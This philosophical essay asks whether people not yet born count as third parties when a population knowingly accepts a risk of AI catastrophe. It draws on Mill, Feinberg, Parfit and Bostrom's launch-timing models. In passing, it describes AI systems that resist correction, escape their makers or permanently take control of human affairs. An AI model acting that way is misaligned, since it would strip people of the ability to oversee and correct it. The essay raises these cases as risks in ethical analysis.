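# Future generations as third parties to a population's acceptance of catastrophic AI risk

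## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who build or use advanced artificial intelligence risk their own lives and, if the warnings about the technology are right, the lives of people who come after them. Moral and political philosophers have long held these two kinds of risk to different standards. A woman who climbs a cliff without a rope may be foolish, but many philosophers think nobody has a right to stop her. If she rolls boulders off the top onto a footpath, anybody may stop her. The question here is which case a whole population would resemble if it knowingly accepted a serious chance of an AI catastrophe, and whether people not yet born can count as third parties, as walkers on the footpath do.

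Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone now alive agrees to let developers build AI systems far more capable than any human being. The living get cures, wealth and perhaps much longer lives if things go well, but humanity dies out or ends up ruined if they go badly. Everyone understands the odds, and nobody deceives or pressures anybody else. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs a similar gamble from the standpoint of people already alive. If a body such as a court or treaty organisation stopped the gamble, would that be paternalism?

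### What could go wrong

"Dies out or ends up ruined" covers three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is a collapse in which AI wrecks much of civilisation, or helps people to wreck it, but survivors go on having children. The third is a lasting loss of human control, in which people might survive in large numbers, even in comfort, but AI systems make the major decisions and nobody can take that power back. An important difference is that collapse and loss of control leave future people to live with the result, while extinction leaves none.

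Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend or check which goals it has. A system much more capable than its makers, with aims that conflict with theirs, could successfully resist correction. Geoffrey Irving worked on these problems at OpenAI and DeepMind, and then as chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and argued that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure is rough and reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

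That estimate is one informed person's judgement and covers only extinction. Many researchers would give a much lower number, but the question about third parties arises even if the risk is far below 50%. A 1% chance of killing everyone would far exceed the risk any regulator tolerates from an aircraft or a power station.

### Paternalism and the harm principle

Paternalism, roughly, means restricting people against their wishes for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it more precisely. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person when they interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy, do so without that person's consent, and do so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Laws requiring seatbelts and motorcycle helmets are the usual examples.

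The word "only" in the third condition matters most here. The entry points out that someone who interferes may also be thinking of the effects on third parties, and that a legislature may pass a law for paternalistic reasons even though other reasons would have justified it. So nobody can tell whether a ban on the gamble is paternalistic just by reading it.

The best-known objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". This is now called the harm principle. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is not enough to justify using power over him. For his own good, others may only argue with him, plead with him and try to persuade him. Mill had in mind the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, and he meant the principle only for people of mature faculties,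 because he thought children need protection even from themselves.

As Saunders stresses in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Mill's principle limits the reasons for interfering, and only indirectly limits which conduct others may interfere with. Mill would reject a ban on taking a catastrophic AI risk if it were justified as protecting the people who accept the risk, but he might well accept an identically worded ban if it were justified as protecting their descendants.

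For Mill, "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public is enough to move conduct out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, presumably even if no damage results.

A defender of the gamble could still appeal to Mill. He thought that when conduct breaches no specific duty and causes no perceptible hurt to any "assignable individual" except the agent, society should put up with any merely contingent injury it does to society, for the sake of freedom. A person born in 2150 is hardly assignable, since no one can name her. On this reading, the injury to posterity is too indefinite to count.

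But the reading fits badly with Mill's last chapter, where he discusses children who also can't be identified beforehand. He calls it "a crime against that being" to bring a child into existence without the ordinary chances of a desirable life, and he defends laws that forbid a couple to marry unless they can support a family.

### Harm as a wrongful setback

This leaves the word "harm" loosely defined. Much of the later debate uses the definition given by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg in his four-volume work on the moral limits of the criminal law. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) counts an act as harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, only if it sets back someone's interests and also wrongs that person by violating a right. Each can happen without the other. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers a setback but isn't wronged. A trespasser who crosses a field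 and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without setting back any interest.

Consent affects whether a person has been wronged. Feinberg renders the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* as the rule that one cannot be wronged by what one consents to. A boxer may suffer the same broken nose as the victim of a street attack, but he has no complaint against the man who broke it. Saunders, who uses "harm" for the setback alone, says that consent cancels the wrongness but not the harm.

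Mill requires consent to be "free, voluntary, and undeceived", and would let a bystander hold a man back from an unsafe bridge long enough to warn him. In the pure case, everyone is assumed to understand the odds, so their consent meets this requirement.

A person's consent also waives only their own complaint. Saunders gives the example of violent pornography, where the performers may fully agree to take part, but society might still intervene if the material harms other women who did not consent. Likewise, eight billion people who accept a risk have given up their own complaints, but no one else's. Mill similarly observed that in a democracy, the "people" who exercise power are not always the people over whom they exercise it. He was thinking of majorities and minorities, but his observation also applies to generations.

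In practice, a restriction on AI would bind a handful of companies and leave most people free to do as they did before, but it could still be paternalistic. A ban on making cigarettes binds manufacturers to protect smokers who accepted the danger, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as "impure" paternalism. A ban on polluting the air is different because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the danger. If everyone alive accepted the risk from AI, stopping the companies to protect the living would resemble the cigarette ban. To resemble the pollution ban, the restriction would have to protect somebody who has not accepted the risk.

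Feinberg sees nothing blameworthy in defending vulnerable parties against dangers they never accepted. People sometimes call this paternalism, but a parent who pulls a small child away from a bigger one who is hitting him overrides no choice of the child's. This offers a reply to critics who might object that speaking for the unborn is itself paternalistic, since nobody has asked them what they want.

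### Can the unborn be harmed at all?

Feinberg thought that some of them can. If someone buries poison and a child digs it up ten years later, it makes no difference that the child had not been conceived when the poison went into the ground. The person who buried it started a chain of events and could have known it would injure somebody.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, rejects the objection that nobody knows who future people will be. He compares them to shadowy forms in the distance. An observer can tell that the forms are people without knowing who or how many they are, and that is reason enough not to throw bombs in their direction. Whoever lives five centuries from now will have an interest in living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and people alive today can damage those interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*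 (2003) adds that the argument does not require future people to hold rights already. They will have rights once they exist, and actions today can frustrate the interests on which those rights will rest. Together, these replies largely answer the worry about assignable individuals.

But they work only for people who will in fact exist. Feinberg illustrated this limit by imagining that all human beings voluntarily agree never to have children again, so that the species ends within a few decades. This would be a deeply moving tragedy, he wrote, yet it "would violate no one's rights", because the people who might have complained never come into existence. Of the older thought experiments, this is perhaps the closest to the pure case, and it counts against restriction. However, Feinberg's pact carries no risk of leaving descendants in a ruined world or under the control of machines, while the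 AI gamble carries both risks. His verdict, if correct, therefore applies only to the gamble's extinction outcomes.

How can an outcome be tragic if it wrongs nobody? Philosophers divide over whether it can even be bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the narrowest form of that view the only people who count are those now alive. Broader forms count everyone who will ever actually exist. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse although it is worse for no particular person, for example because it contains fewer good lives. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates a strong person-affecting view, on which an act harms a person only if it leaves that same person worse off than they would otherwise have been, from a weak one that makes no comparison with never existing.)

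On the narrowest person-affecting view, everyone who counts in the pure case has accepted the gamble, so little remains to discuss. If everyone who will ever exist counts, that includes descendants who would live through a collapse or a loss of control, but not the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. On an impersonal view, extinction may be the worst result of all, but the harm principle still would not cover it, because a loss that falls on nobody is not harm to others in Mill's sense or Feinberg's. A law against it would be closer to what Feinberg calls legal moralism, the use of law to prevent wrongs that harm no one, which he rejected.

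### The argument in four steps

The case for treating future generations as third parties can now be set out as an argument.

1. Accepting a risk licenses it only for the people who accept it.
2. Future people would bear part of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and they have not accepted it.
3. Imposing a grave risk on people who have not accepted it is harm to others.
4. So a restriction that protects future people from the gamble need not be paternalism.

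Step 1 follows from how consent works, and few people will dispute it. But it leaves open what the living would be accepting, which section 2 covers. Step 2 requires classifying the people the risk falls on, which section 3 does.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 3. Large choices change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so an act that seems to harm future people may also be the reason they exist. This is the non-identity problem, which *Harm and Climate Change, Part II* (Sinclair, 2013) illustrates with a choice between a coal plant and wind turbines. Section 4 covers whether people in that position can be harmed, and section 5 covers whether anyone has a claim to come into existence. If step 3 fails for extinction, there may still be reasons against extinction that don't depend on there being a victim, which section 6 covers.

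The conclusion in step 4 answers only one objection to a restriction and does not show that anyone should impose it. Mill held that harm to others makes only a prima facie case for control, and that control can bring greater evils than it prevents. Feinberg likewise treats the prevention of harm as a good reason that other reasons may outweigh, and asks whether some equally effective means would do less harm. Sections 7 to 9 therefore cover the losses from restricting and from not restricting, what people now alive want for their successors, and who could have the authority to act for them.

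The pure case assumes that everyone alive accepts the gamble. This is unrealistic, since polls show that living people disagree about AI, and infants could not join an agreement even if all the adults reached one. Anyone who rejects the gamble is already a third party, and the harm principle protects them without any appeal to the unborn. The assumption is useful because, while there are living dissenters, a restriction can always rest on their claims, which makes it hard to tell whether future people add anything to the case for it. If everyone alive has agreed, that case has to rest on the unborn alone.

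## Work out what living people would be accepting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the fullest case that people now alive could rationally accept a high risk of AI catastrophe. Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within decades anyway. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might change that by curing disease and reversing ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom asks how high the risk of killing everyone could be before building a superintelligence stopped being worthwhile for people now alive.

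### The 97% threshold

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

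If x is the chance of a bad launch, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more as long as x is below about 97%. At Irving's estimate of 50%, a launch would raise the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 700.

Almost all of this depends on the 1,400-year figure. Suppose AI cures many diseases but doesn't slow ageing, so that success gives people 60 more years of life instead of 40. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, and at Irving's 50% a launch would cut expected remaining life to 30 years. So whether the gamble is good for living people depends largely on whether AI could stop ageing soon enough to help them.

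Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides, and because he leaves out stranger possibilities such as copying a mind into a computer. But he models death rates as falling on the day of the launch. He accepts elsewhere in the paper that medical advances from weaker AI would take time to pass clinical trials and reach the whole world, and a superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

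The general version of the rule is that launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. When the death rate is constant, remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the 33% threshold doubles to 67%, while the 97% threshold hardly moves, reaching 98.6%.

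### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom prefers to compare the AI race to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as its opponents often do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. The patient also has to decide when to have it, because a more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die waiting.

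The 97% threshold ignores this last option, because it only compares launching now with never launching. In the next model, the risk of catastrophe starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of everything else. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

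(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. At that point another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, most of whom would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss cancel.

The formula gives these waits before the best launch date:

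| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is often better. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough for researchers to finish most of the work.

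If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives the average person 700 expected years of life. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, even though roughly a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. So a population that cared only about its own survival, and not about future generations, would turn down an immediate launch at a risk far below 97%. It might well want a law making developers wait nine years.

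Bostrom then varies how much the extra years are worth. If people discount future years at 3% a year, centuries of additional life are worth much less to them, and the 9.4-year wait becomes about 11 years. He stresses that discounting rarely produces very long delays. It has a much larger effect on the simplest model, whose 97% threshold assumes that people value a year of life in the thirty-second century as much as next year. A 3% discount rate lowers that threshold to about 44%.

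If life after the launch is also twice as good, delay postpones something better, so the best wait drops to just under seven years. But however good life might become, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would still do best to wait about three and a half years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this reluctance with constant relative risk aversion, a standard formula from economics, and sets its curvature at 0.26, a typical value in health research. With that curvature, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the simplest threshold falls only from 97% to about 93%. But someone with those preferences would also accept a 40% risk of immediate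 death to double their remaining years, which most people probably wouldn't.

The more elaborate models assume that safety research moves at a moderate pace before the dangerous system exists, rapidly once researchers have the real thing to study, and more slowly when the easier problems run out. In many of these models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then delay full deployment by some months or a few years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

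Better medicine from another source would greatly weaken the case for haste, which rests mostly on deaths from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. He treats this as a variation on the main models and doesn't estimate how likely it is, though that estimate would matter a lot.

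### The old and the young

The figures so far are for an average person, but no single launch date is best for everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. People in the first group have less to lose, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

Under the timing formula, how long a person does best to wait for launch depends heavily on how long they have left to live. If two people face the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, the one with ten years left does best to wait about four months, while the one with sixty years left does best to wait nearly thirteen years. An immediate launch would give the second person 700 expected years of life instead of about 1,000.

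Many writers on public policy think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours a still earlier launch, because the people who would gain most from it are mostly the worse off. He rejects the objection that the young should come first because a person of eighty has already had a full life. Old age looks unattractive, he says, because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and a successful launch would remove much of that. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

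These conflicts make "accepting the gamble" ambiguous. A person may prefer a launch now to no launch ever, and still much prefer a launch in ten years to a launch now. On Bostrom's main assumptions, nearly everyone has reason to prefer a launch now to none. But if the whole population agreed to an immediate launch, many young people would be agreeing to something worse for them than a delay, perhaps for the sake of their grandparents.

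### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom explicitly considers only existing people, which is the narrowest version of what he calls a person-affecting perspective. He leaves the impersonal perspective for later work, though he notes that his 2003 paper on delay showed that, from that perspective, very long waits can be best if they make extinction less likely.

Critics have attacked this restriction harder than anything else in the paper. He replied online that he would not defend the perspective as correct, or as his view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament, and that it is useful to know what that party would vote for. He also said that governments in practice give little weight to people not yet conceived.

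This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. But Bostrom assumes from the start that only living people count, so his result can't be evidence for that view. The finding that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh even a very high risk of extinction applies only to living people, and leaves open whether anyone else has a claim.

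Some critics say the calculation fails even as an account of what living people want, because most people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. On family, Bostrom answers that concern for children and grandchildren gives the old a reason to favour delay, while concern for parents and grandparents gives the young a reason to favour haste, and he thinks the two roughly balance. The wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart. He accepts that people have this wish, but says it belongs in a different analysis.

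Bostrom's model could not represent that wish in any case. He explains in a note that his probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population he expects to die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. For someone who cares only about her own survival, the two are equivalent, because she has a 3% chance either way. But in the second case about 240 million people survive and can have children, while in the first there is a 97% chance that no one is ever born after that. It is not irrational to care about this difference, which the model leaves out entirely.

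The model also has no outcome worse than death. Both quality weights must be positive, and death is the only bad outcome. Yet a lasting loss of human control could leave people alive for a very long time in conditions they would hate, perhaps under the rule of whoever the AI systems obeyed. If there were a 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest tolerable risk of death would fall from 97% to 77%, because that 10% would replace good outcomes with equally bad ones. Bostrom argues that people could tolerate an even higher chance of building a misaligned superintelligence because it might not kill everyone, but that follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

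### Prudence and agreement

Even if the calculation is right and the gamble is in the interest of every person alive, that does not mean they have accepted it. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would benefit a patient still has to ask her. She may refuse for reasons of her own, even bad ones, or for no reason at all.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He is particularly alarmed that launching immediately is the best choice in some of the models even at a 95% risk of disaster. In the basic timing model, this happens only when safety research achieves almost nothing, so waiting would just let more people die. But his complaint about consent doesn't depend on how high the risk is.

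Häggström had already argued for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent because, with eight billion people, that would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks goes a bit far.

If two-thirds of the world agreed to the risk, about 2.7 billion people would not have, and the majority cannot waive their complaints for them. A vote may still give a government authority to act, as when it builds a power station that some of the neighbours oppose. But that authority comes from the political system and the limits it places on majorities, and it needs a separate defence when the risk is everybody's death. Calling a majority vote consent hides this, along with the fact that children too young to vote would bear the risk for longest.

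A majority might not agree to anything like Bostrom's thresholds. Häggström guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95% or 20% or even 1%, and would think you had lost your mind. He offers no survey to support this guess. Even enthusiasts can be cautious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and has put his own at perhaps 2%. His figure doesn't contradict Bostrom's, because it concerns knowledge rather than centuries of life, but it shows that a thoughtful person's stated limit can be far below what a life-expectancy calculation would allow.

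A defender of an early launch could answer that people are confused, and would want what the calculation recommends if they understood their own interests. Häggström replies that this is a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing them all. His description seems right, because a company that launched a superintelligence over the objections of most of the world because the expected life-years favoured it would be overriding people's choices for their own good. Mill's objection to paternalism would then count against the launch, though it doesn't in the pure case, because there everyone alive has been asked and has said yes.

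## Sort the people the risk falls on

The case for a restriction needs people who would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe without having accepted it. Many of them are not yet born, but some are already alive, and those not yet born are in very different positions from one another. There are four groups:

- living people who cannot consent, such as infants
- people who will exist anyway, meaning future people who will be born whichever option the living choose
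- choice-dependent people, meaning future people who will be born only if the living choose one particular option
- possible people who never exist, meaning those who would have been born had humanity survived, and are not born because it did not

### Living people who cannot consent

The pure case sets aside infants, who can't agree to anything. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) uses United Nations figures to put births in 2025 at 132 million. At that rate, more than 600 million people are under five. Older children, people with advanced dementia and people in comas add to the number who can't agree. Waiting for the infants to grow up doesn't solve the problem, because new ones are born just as fast.

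Parents consent to dangerous operations on their children and might accept this risk for them too, but they are supposed to decide for the child's sake. Under Bostrom's timing formula, a newborn has even more reason than a young adult to wait for a safer launch. A mother who agrees to an immediate launch because it might save her dying father may have an excellent reason, but she isn't deciding for her baby's sake.

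So infants are third parties, as living dissenters are. It is harder to say how much of their position applies to people who don't exist yet.

### Harm to people who will exist anyway

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, radiation leaks from the tank and kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked, so if he had checked, they would not have been harmed.

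His neglect therefore made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which philosophers call comparative harm. None of them existed when he neglected the tank, but Parfit thinks this doesn't excuse him.

This is close to Feinberg's buried poison, but it makes the reason for the complaint clearer. Each victim can compare her life with the life she herself would have had. Suppose an engineer skips a safety test on an AI system that runs a city's water supply, and nine years later a fault the test would have caught poisons a six-year-old child. If the child would have been born whether or not the engineer ran the test, she has the same complaint as the technician's victims.

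Parfit's assumption that the same people would exist either way is generous over two hundred years. A technician who stayed to check the tank would get home late, and that alone might eventually change who his descendants were and whom they married. But the example only has to show that when the assumption holds, it doesn't matter that these people don't exist yet. The assumption is also much safer over the years or decades in which people expect an AI catastrophe than over centuries.

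### How an AI policy changes who is born

A decision about whether to allow superintelligence would affect far more than one man's evening. Through a series of ordinary steps, it could change which children are born even in a town with no AI company.

Every person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child. Even philosophers who think a person could in principle have come from other cells accept that the later child would be someone else. On their view, as Parfit explains it, if Plato's parents had been childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato.

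A major AI policy changes how people spend their days. If governments allow the work, companies hire engineers and build data centres, and some people move for the jobs and meet partners they would never have met. Many more people stay with the same partner but go to bed at a different hour because they gained or lost a job or stayed up for the news. In Parfit's example, the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which he says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

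A child who would not otherwise have existed grows up, makes friends, takes a job and marries, which changes when other people have children and with whom. Parfit compares the growing share of people who owe their existence to a policy to "ripples in a pool". He thinks that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the alternative policy. He asks how many people today could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

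The political theorist Jörg Tremmel thinks the non-identity argument gives far too much weight to any one policy. In *The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019), he traces the ancestry of a child born in 2020. Her parents met in a disco, and her father was in town only because a coal mine had stayed open. Further back, her existence depended on a summer without sun in 1816 and on a roof tile that killed a Roman legionary in the year 20. Because there are so many causes, Tremmel considers a single climate policy's contribution insignificant. He points out that a judge in an arson case doesn't list the oxygen in the air among the causes of the fire.

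Jonas Harney, writing in the same issue of Intergenerational Justice Review, replies that causes which came before a decision are the same whichever way the decision goes. The roof tile fell in either case. Comparative harm depends on whether this child would have been born under the other option, and a policy can determine that even if it explains very little about her. Tremmel may be right about how lawyers and statisticians pick out causes, but comparative harm doesn't depend on which causes are important.

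### How fast the change spreads

Axel Gosseries (2023), in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity*, discusses cases in which some future people will exist whichever option is chosen, while the existence of others depends on the choice. His critic Filippo Magni thinks two options could lead to entirely different populations only in the very remote future. Gosseries suspects this happens sooner, and says the disagreement is factual and that actuarial science might help resolve it.

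As a toy model with an invented rate, suppose that each year a policy alters 10% of the conceptions it has not yet affected.

| Years after the decision | Conceptions still unaffected (toy model) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Under these assumptions, only a limited number of the people conceived after the decision will exist anyway, however long humanity lasts. Adding up the unaffected share of births for every future year gives nine years' worth, or about 1.2 billion people at the current rate. If the policy altered half of the remaining conceptions each year, the total would be one year's worth, about 130 million.

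The true rate could well be higher than 10%. Harney holds that virtually any small act can change who exists in the distant future, and a decision to build superintelligence would be in the news everywhere within a day. However fast its effects spread, the decision can't change which children are already in the womb when it is made. At any time there are about 100 million of these children, counting only pregnancies that end in a birth.

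### The decision to build and the launch

So far the comparison has been between making one decision and not making it. But building a superintelligence would involve many decisions over several years, and the same child can stand in a different relation to each.

Suppose governments agree to let companies build a superintelligence, and the companies launch it ten years later. A girl is born in the fifth year to parents who met while working at a new data centre. The launch goes wrong and kills everyone, including her.

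She would never have existed without the decision to build, so that decision did not make her worse off. But by launch day she is five years old, and she would have gone on living if the companies had called off the launch. So the launch harms her in the same ordinary sense as it harms her parents.

Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, defends the general point against the philosopher Thomas Schwartz, who argued that no long-range policy can harm distant generations, because different policies produce different people. Carter answers that someone whose existence depends on one act can still be harmed by another. In his example, an electorate votes for nuclear power, and workers later choose to bury a container of waste at site A rather than site B, thirty miles away. In the distant future the container cracks and kills a passer-by. Even if the vote determined who would be alive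 by then, Carter thinks it very unlikely that the choice of site did. The passer-by would have existed and survived if the workers had chosen site B.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. If Harney is right about small acts, sending the workers thirty miles down the road would change who was alive by the time the container cracked. Carter's distinction is easier to defend when the injury follows soon after the act, as it would if a launch killed people within days or months.

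Climate ethicists have a version of the argument that applies at any given moment. Further emissions will harm people whose identities are already fixed by then, whether or not they have been born. This gives a reason to cut emissions quickly, even for someone who thinks an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Corvino (2025), in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, credits Lukas Tank with first stating this version in full.

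Corvino shows that the argument has a drawback. Anyone who relies on it can't say that emissions before 1980 harmed people conceived after that year, who make up more than 70% of those now alive, because without those emissions they would not exist. Similarly, the girl in the AI case has a complaint against the people who launched the system, but not the same complaint against the people who decided ten years earlier to build it.

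Carter also blames the voters, because they chose a policy that would probably lead workers to harm someone. That seems fair. A firm that hires a reckless driver similarly shares the blame for a crash. But the vote itself left the victim no worse off, so Carter can only blame the voters for helping to bring about a harm that other people did.

The girl would be one of about 1.3 billion people born in the ten years between the decision and the launch, based on projections reported by Ritchie and Mathieu that births will stay at around 135 million a year for the next two decades. In the toy model, roughly 770 million of these people would have been born without the decision, and about 550 million owe their existence to it. This difference no longer matters on launch day, because everyone in both groups who is still alive is a child under ten whom the launch can harm.

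About one person in seven alive on launch day would have been born since the agreement and so would have had no part in it. More than half a billion of the people who did agree would have died by then, since 63 million people died in 2025 and annual deaths are expected to rise. A population that wanted everyone's consent to launch would have to ask again, and the youngest would still be unable to answer.

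The developers can still refuse to launch on the day, and if they refuse, the girl lives. This is true even if, as a defender of the gamble might reply, building and launching are parts of one plan and she owes her life to the whole plan. A couple who had a daughter only because they intended to kill her at five would still wrong her by killing her, even though she would not have existed without that intention.

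The reply is stronger when there is no later choice. If a system escaped its makers during training, or if the first decision started a process that nobody could stop, the girl's birth and her death might both result from one act. Separating the two decisions also doesn't settle whether the launch was a bad bet for her. If the risk was tiny and success would have ended most disease, someone acting in her interests might have taken the bet, but they would have to justify it to her without appealing to her consent.

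### Who suffers what

The groups fare very differently in the three kinds of catastrophe.

| Group | Extinction | Collapse with survivors | Lasting loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people who cannot consent | They die, most of them in childhood | Many die, and the rest grow up in the wreckage | They grow up without power over the major decisions, perhaps in comfort |
| People who will exist anyway | Those born before the catastrophe die in it | Many die, and the rest lose the safer lives they would have had | They lose a say they would otherwise have had |
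| Choice-dependent people | Those born before the catastrophe die in it, and no more are born | Generation after generation is born into the wreckage | Generation after generation is born under AI control and cannot end it |
| Possible people who never exist | They are never born | None, although fewer people may be born | None, unless humanity later dies out |

A collapse would change who is born. War, hunger and power failures would disrupt the lives of nearly every couple on earth, so almost everyone conceived afterwards would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. The people who will exist anyway would therefore be mostly those conceived before the collapse, and nearly everyone born in the centuries after it would be choice-dependent. A sudden loss of control could have much the same effect.

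Which future people the risk falls on depends on the outcome, so "future generations" should not be treated as one group. If a launch killed everyone a year after the decision to build, the dead would include about 130 million people born during that year, and no one would be born after them. If AI systems took control and births continued at the present rate, about 13 billion people would be born under their control in the first century alone. If a collapse cut births to a tenth of the present number, 1.3 billion people would still be born in its aftermath over a hundred years. Extinction therefore has the fewest future victims of the three, unless people who are never born also count, which section 5 considers.

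A simpler case might rest only on infants and people who will exist anyway, since a ban that protects them will usually protect everyone else. Magni proposes a similar approach to duties to the future in general. Gosseries compares the proposal to a society with two racial groups that derives its duties to one group entirely from its duties to the other. That society might treat both groups correctly, but it would treat one of them correctly for the wrong reason. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025) replies that arguments from the overlap between generations can justify more than Gosseries allows.

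The shortcut's weakness also matters in practice for AI. Suppose a system served people well for 150 years and then permanently took control from them. Everyone alive at the launch would be dead by then, and so would nearly everyone who would have existed without the launch, unless the system had greatly extended their lives. Almost all the people who suffered would owe their existence to the launch, like the victims in Parfit's Risky Policy, the example that opens section 4.

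## Test whether choice-dependent people can be harmed

In Parfit's Risky Policy case, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least two centuries, but one carries risks after that and gives people a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime. The community picks the risky policy, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. Their lives were still worth living, and none of them would have been born under the safe policy, so the community's choice was not worse for any of them.

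An AI launch could have the same structure. Suppose developers rush a superintelligence into use when another ten years of safety work would have made it controllable. Nobody dies, but AI systems permanently take control of human affairs. Joan is born ninety years later. She is healthy, likes her work and has close friends. But the systems decide where she may live, what she may study and whether she may have children, and no vote, court or strike can change their decisions. She is still glad to be alive. If the developers had waited, humanity would have stayed in control, and other people would have lived in place of Joan and everyone she knows.

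### Why it seems that nobody has harmed Joan

The argument runs as follows.

1. Joan would never have existed if the developers had delayed the launch.
2. Her life is worth living, so the rushed launch was not worse for her than never existing.
3. An act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. So the rushed launch did not harm Joan, or anyone else in her position.
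5. Society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others.
6. So society may not use force to stop a rushed launch for the sake of people like Joan.

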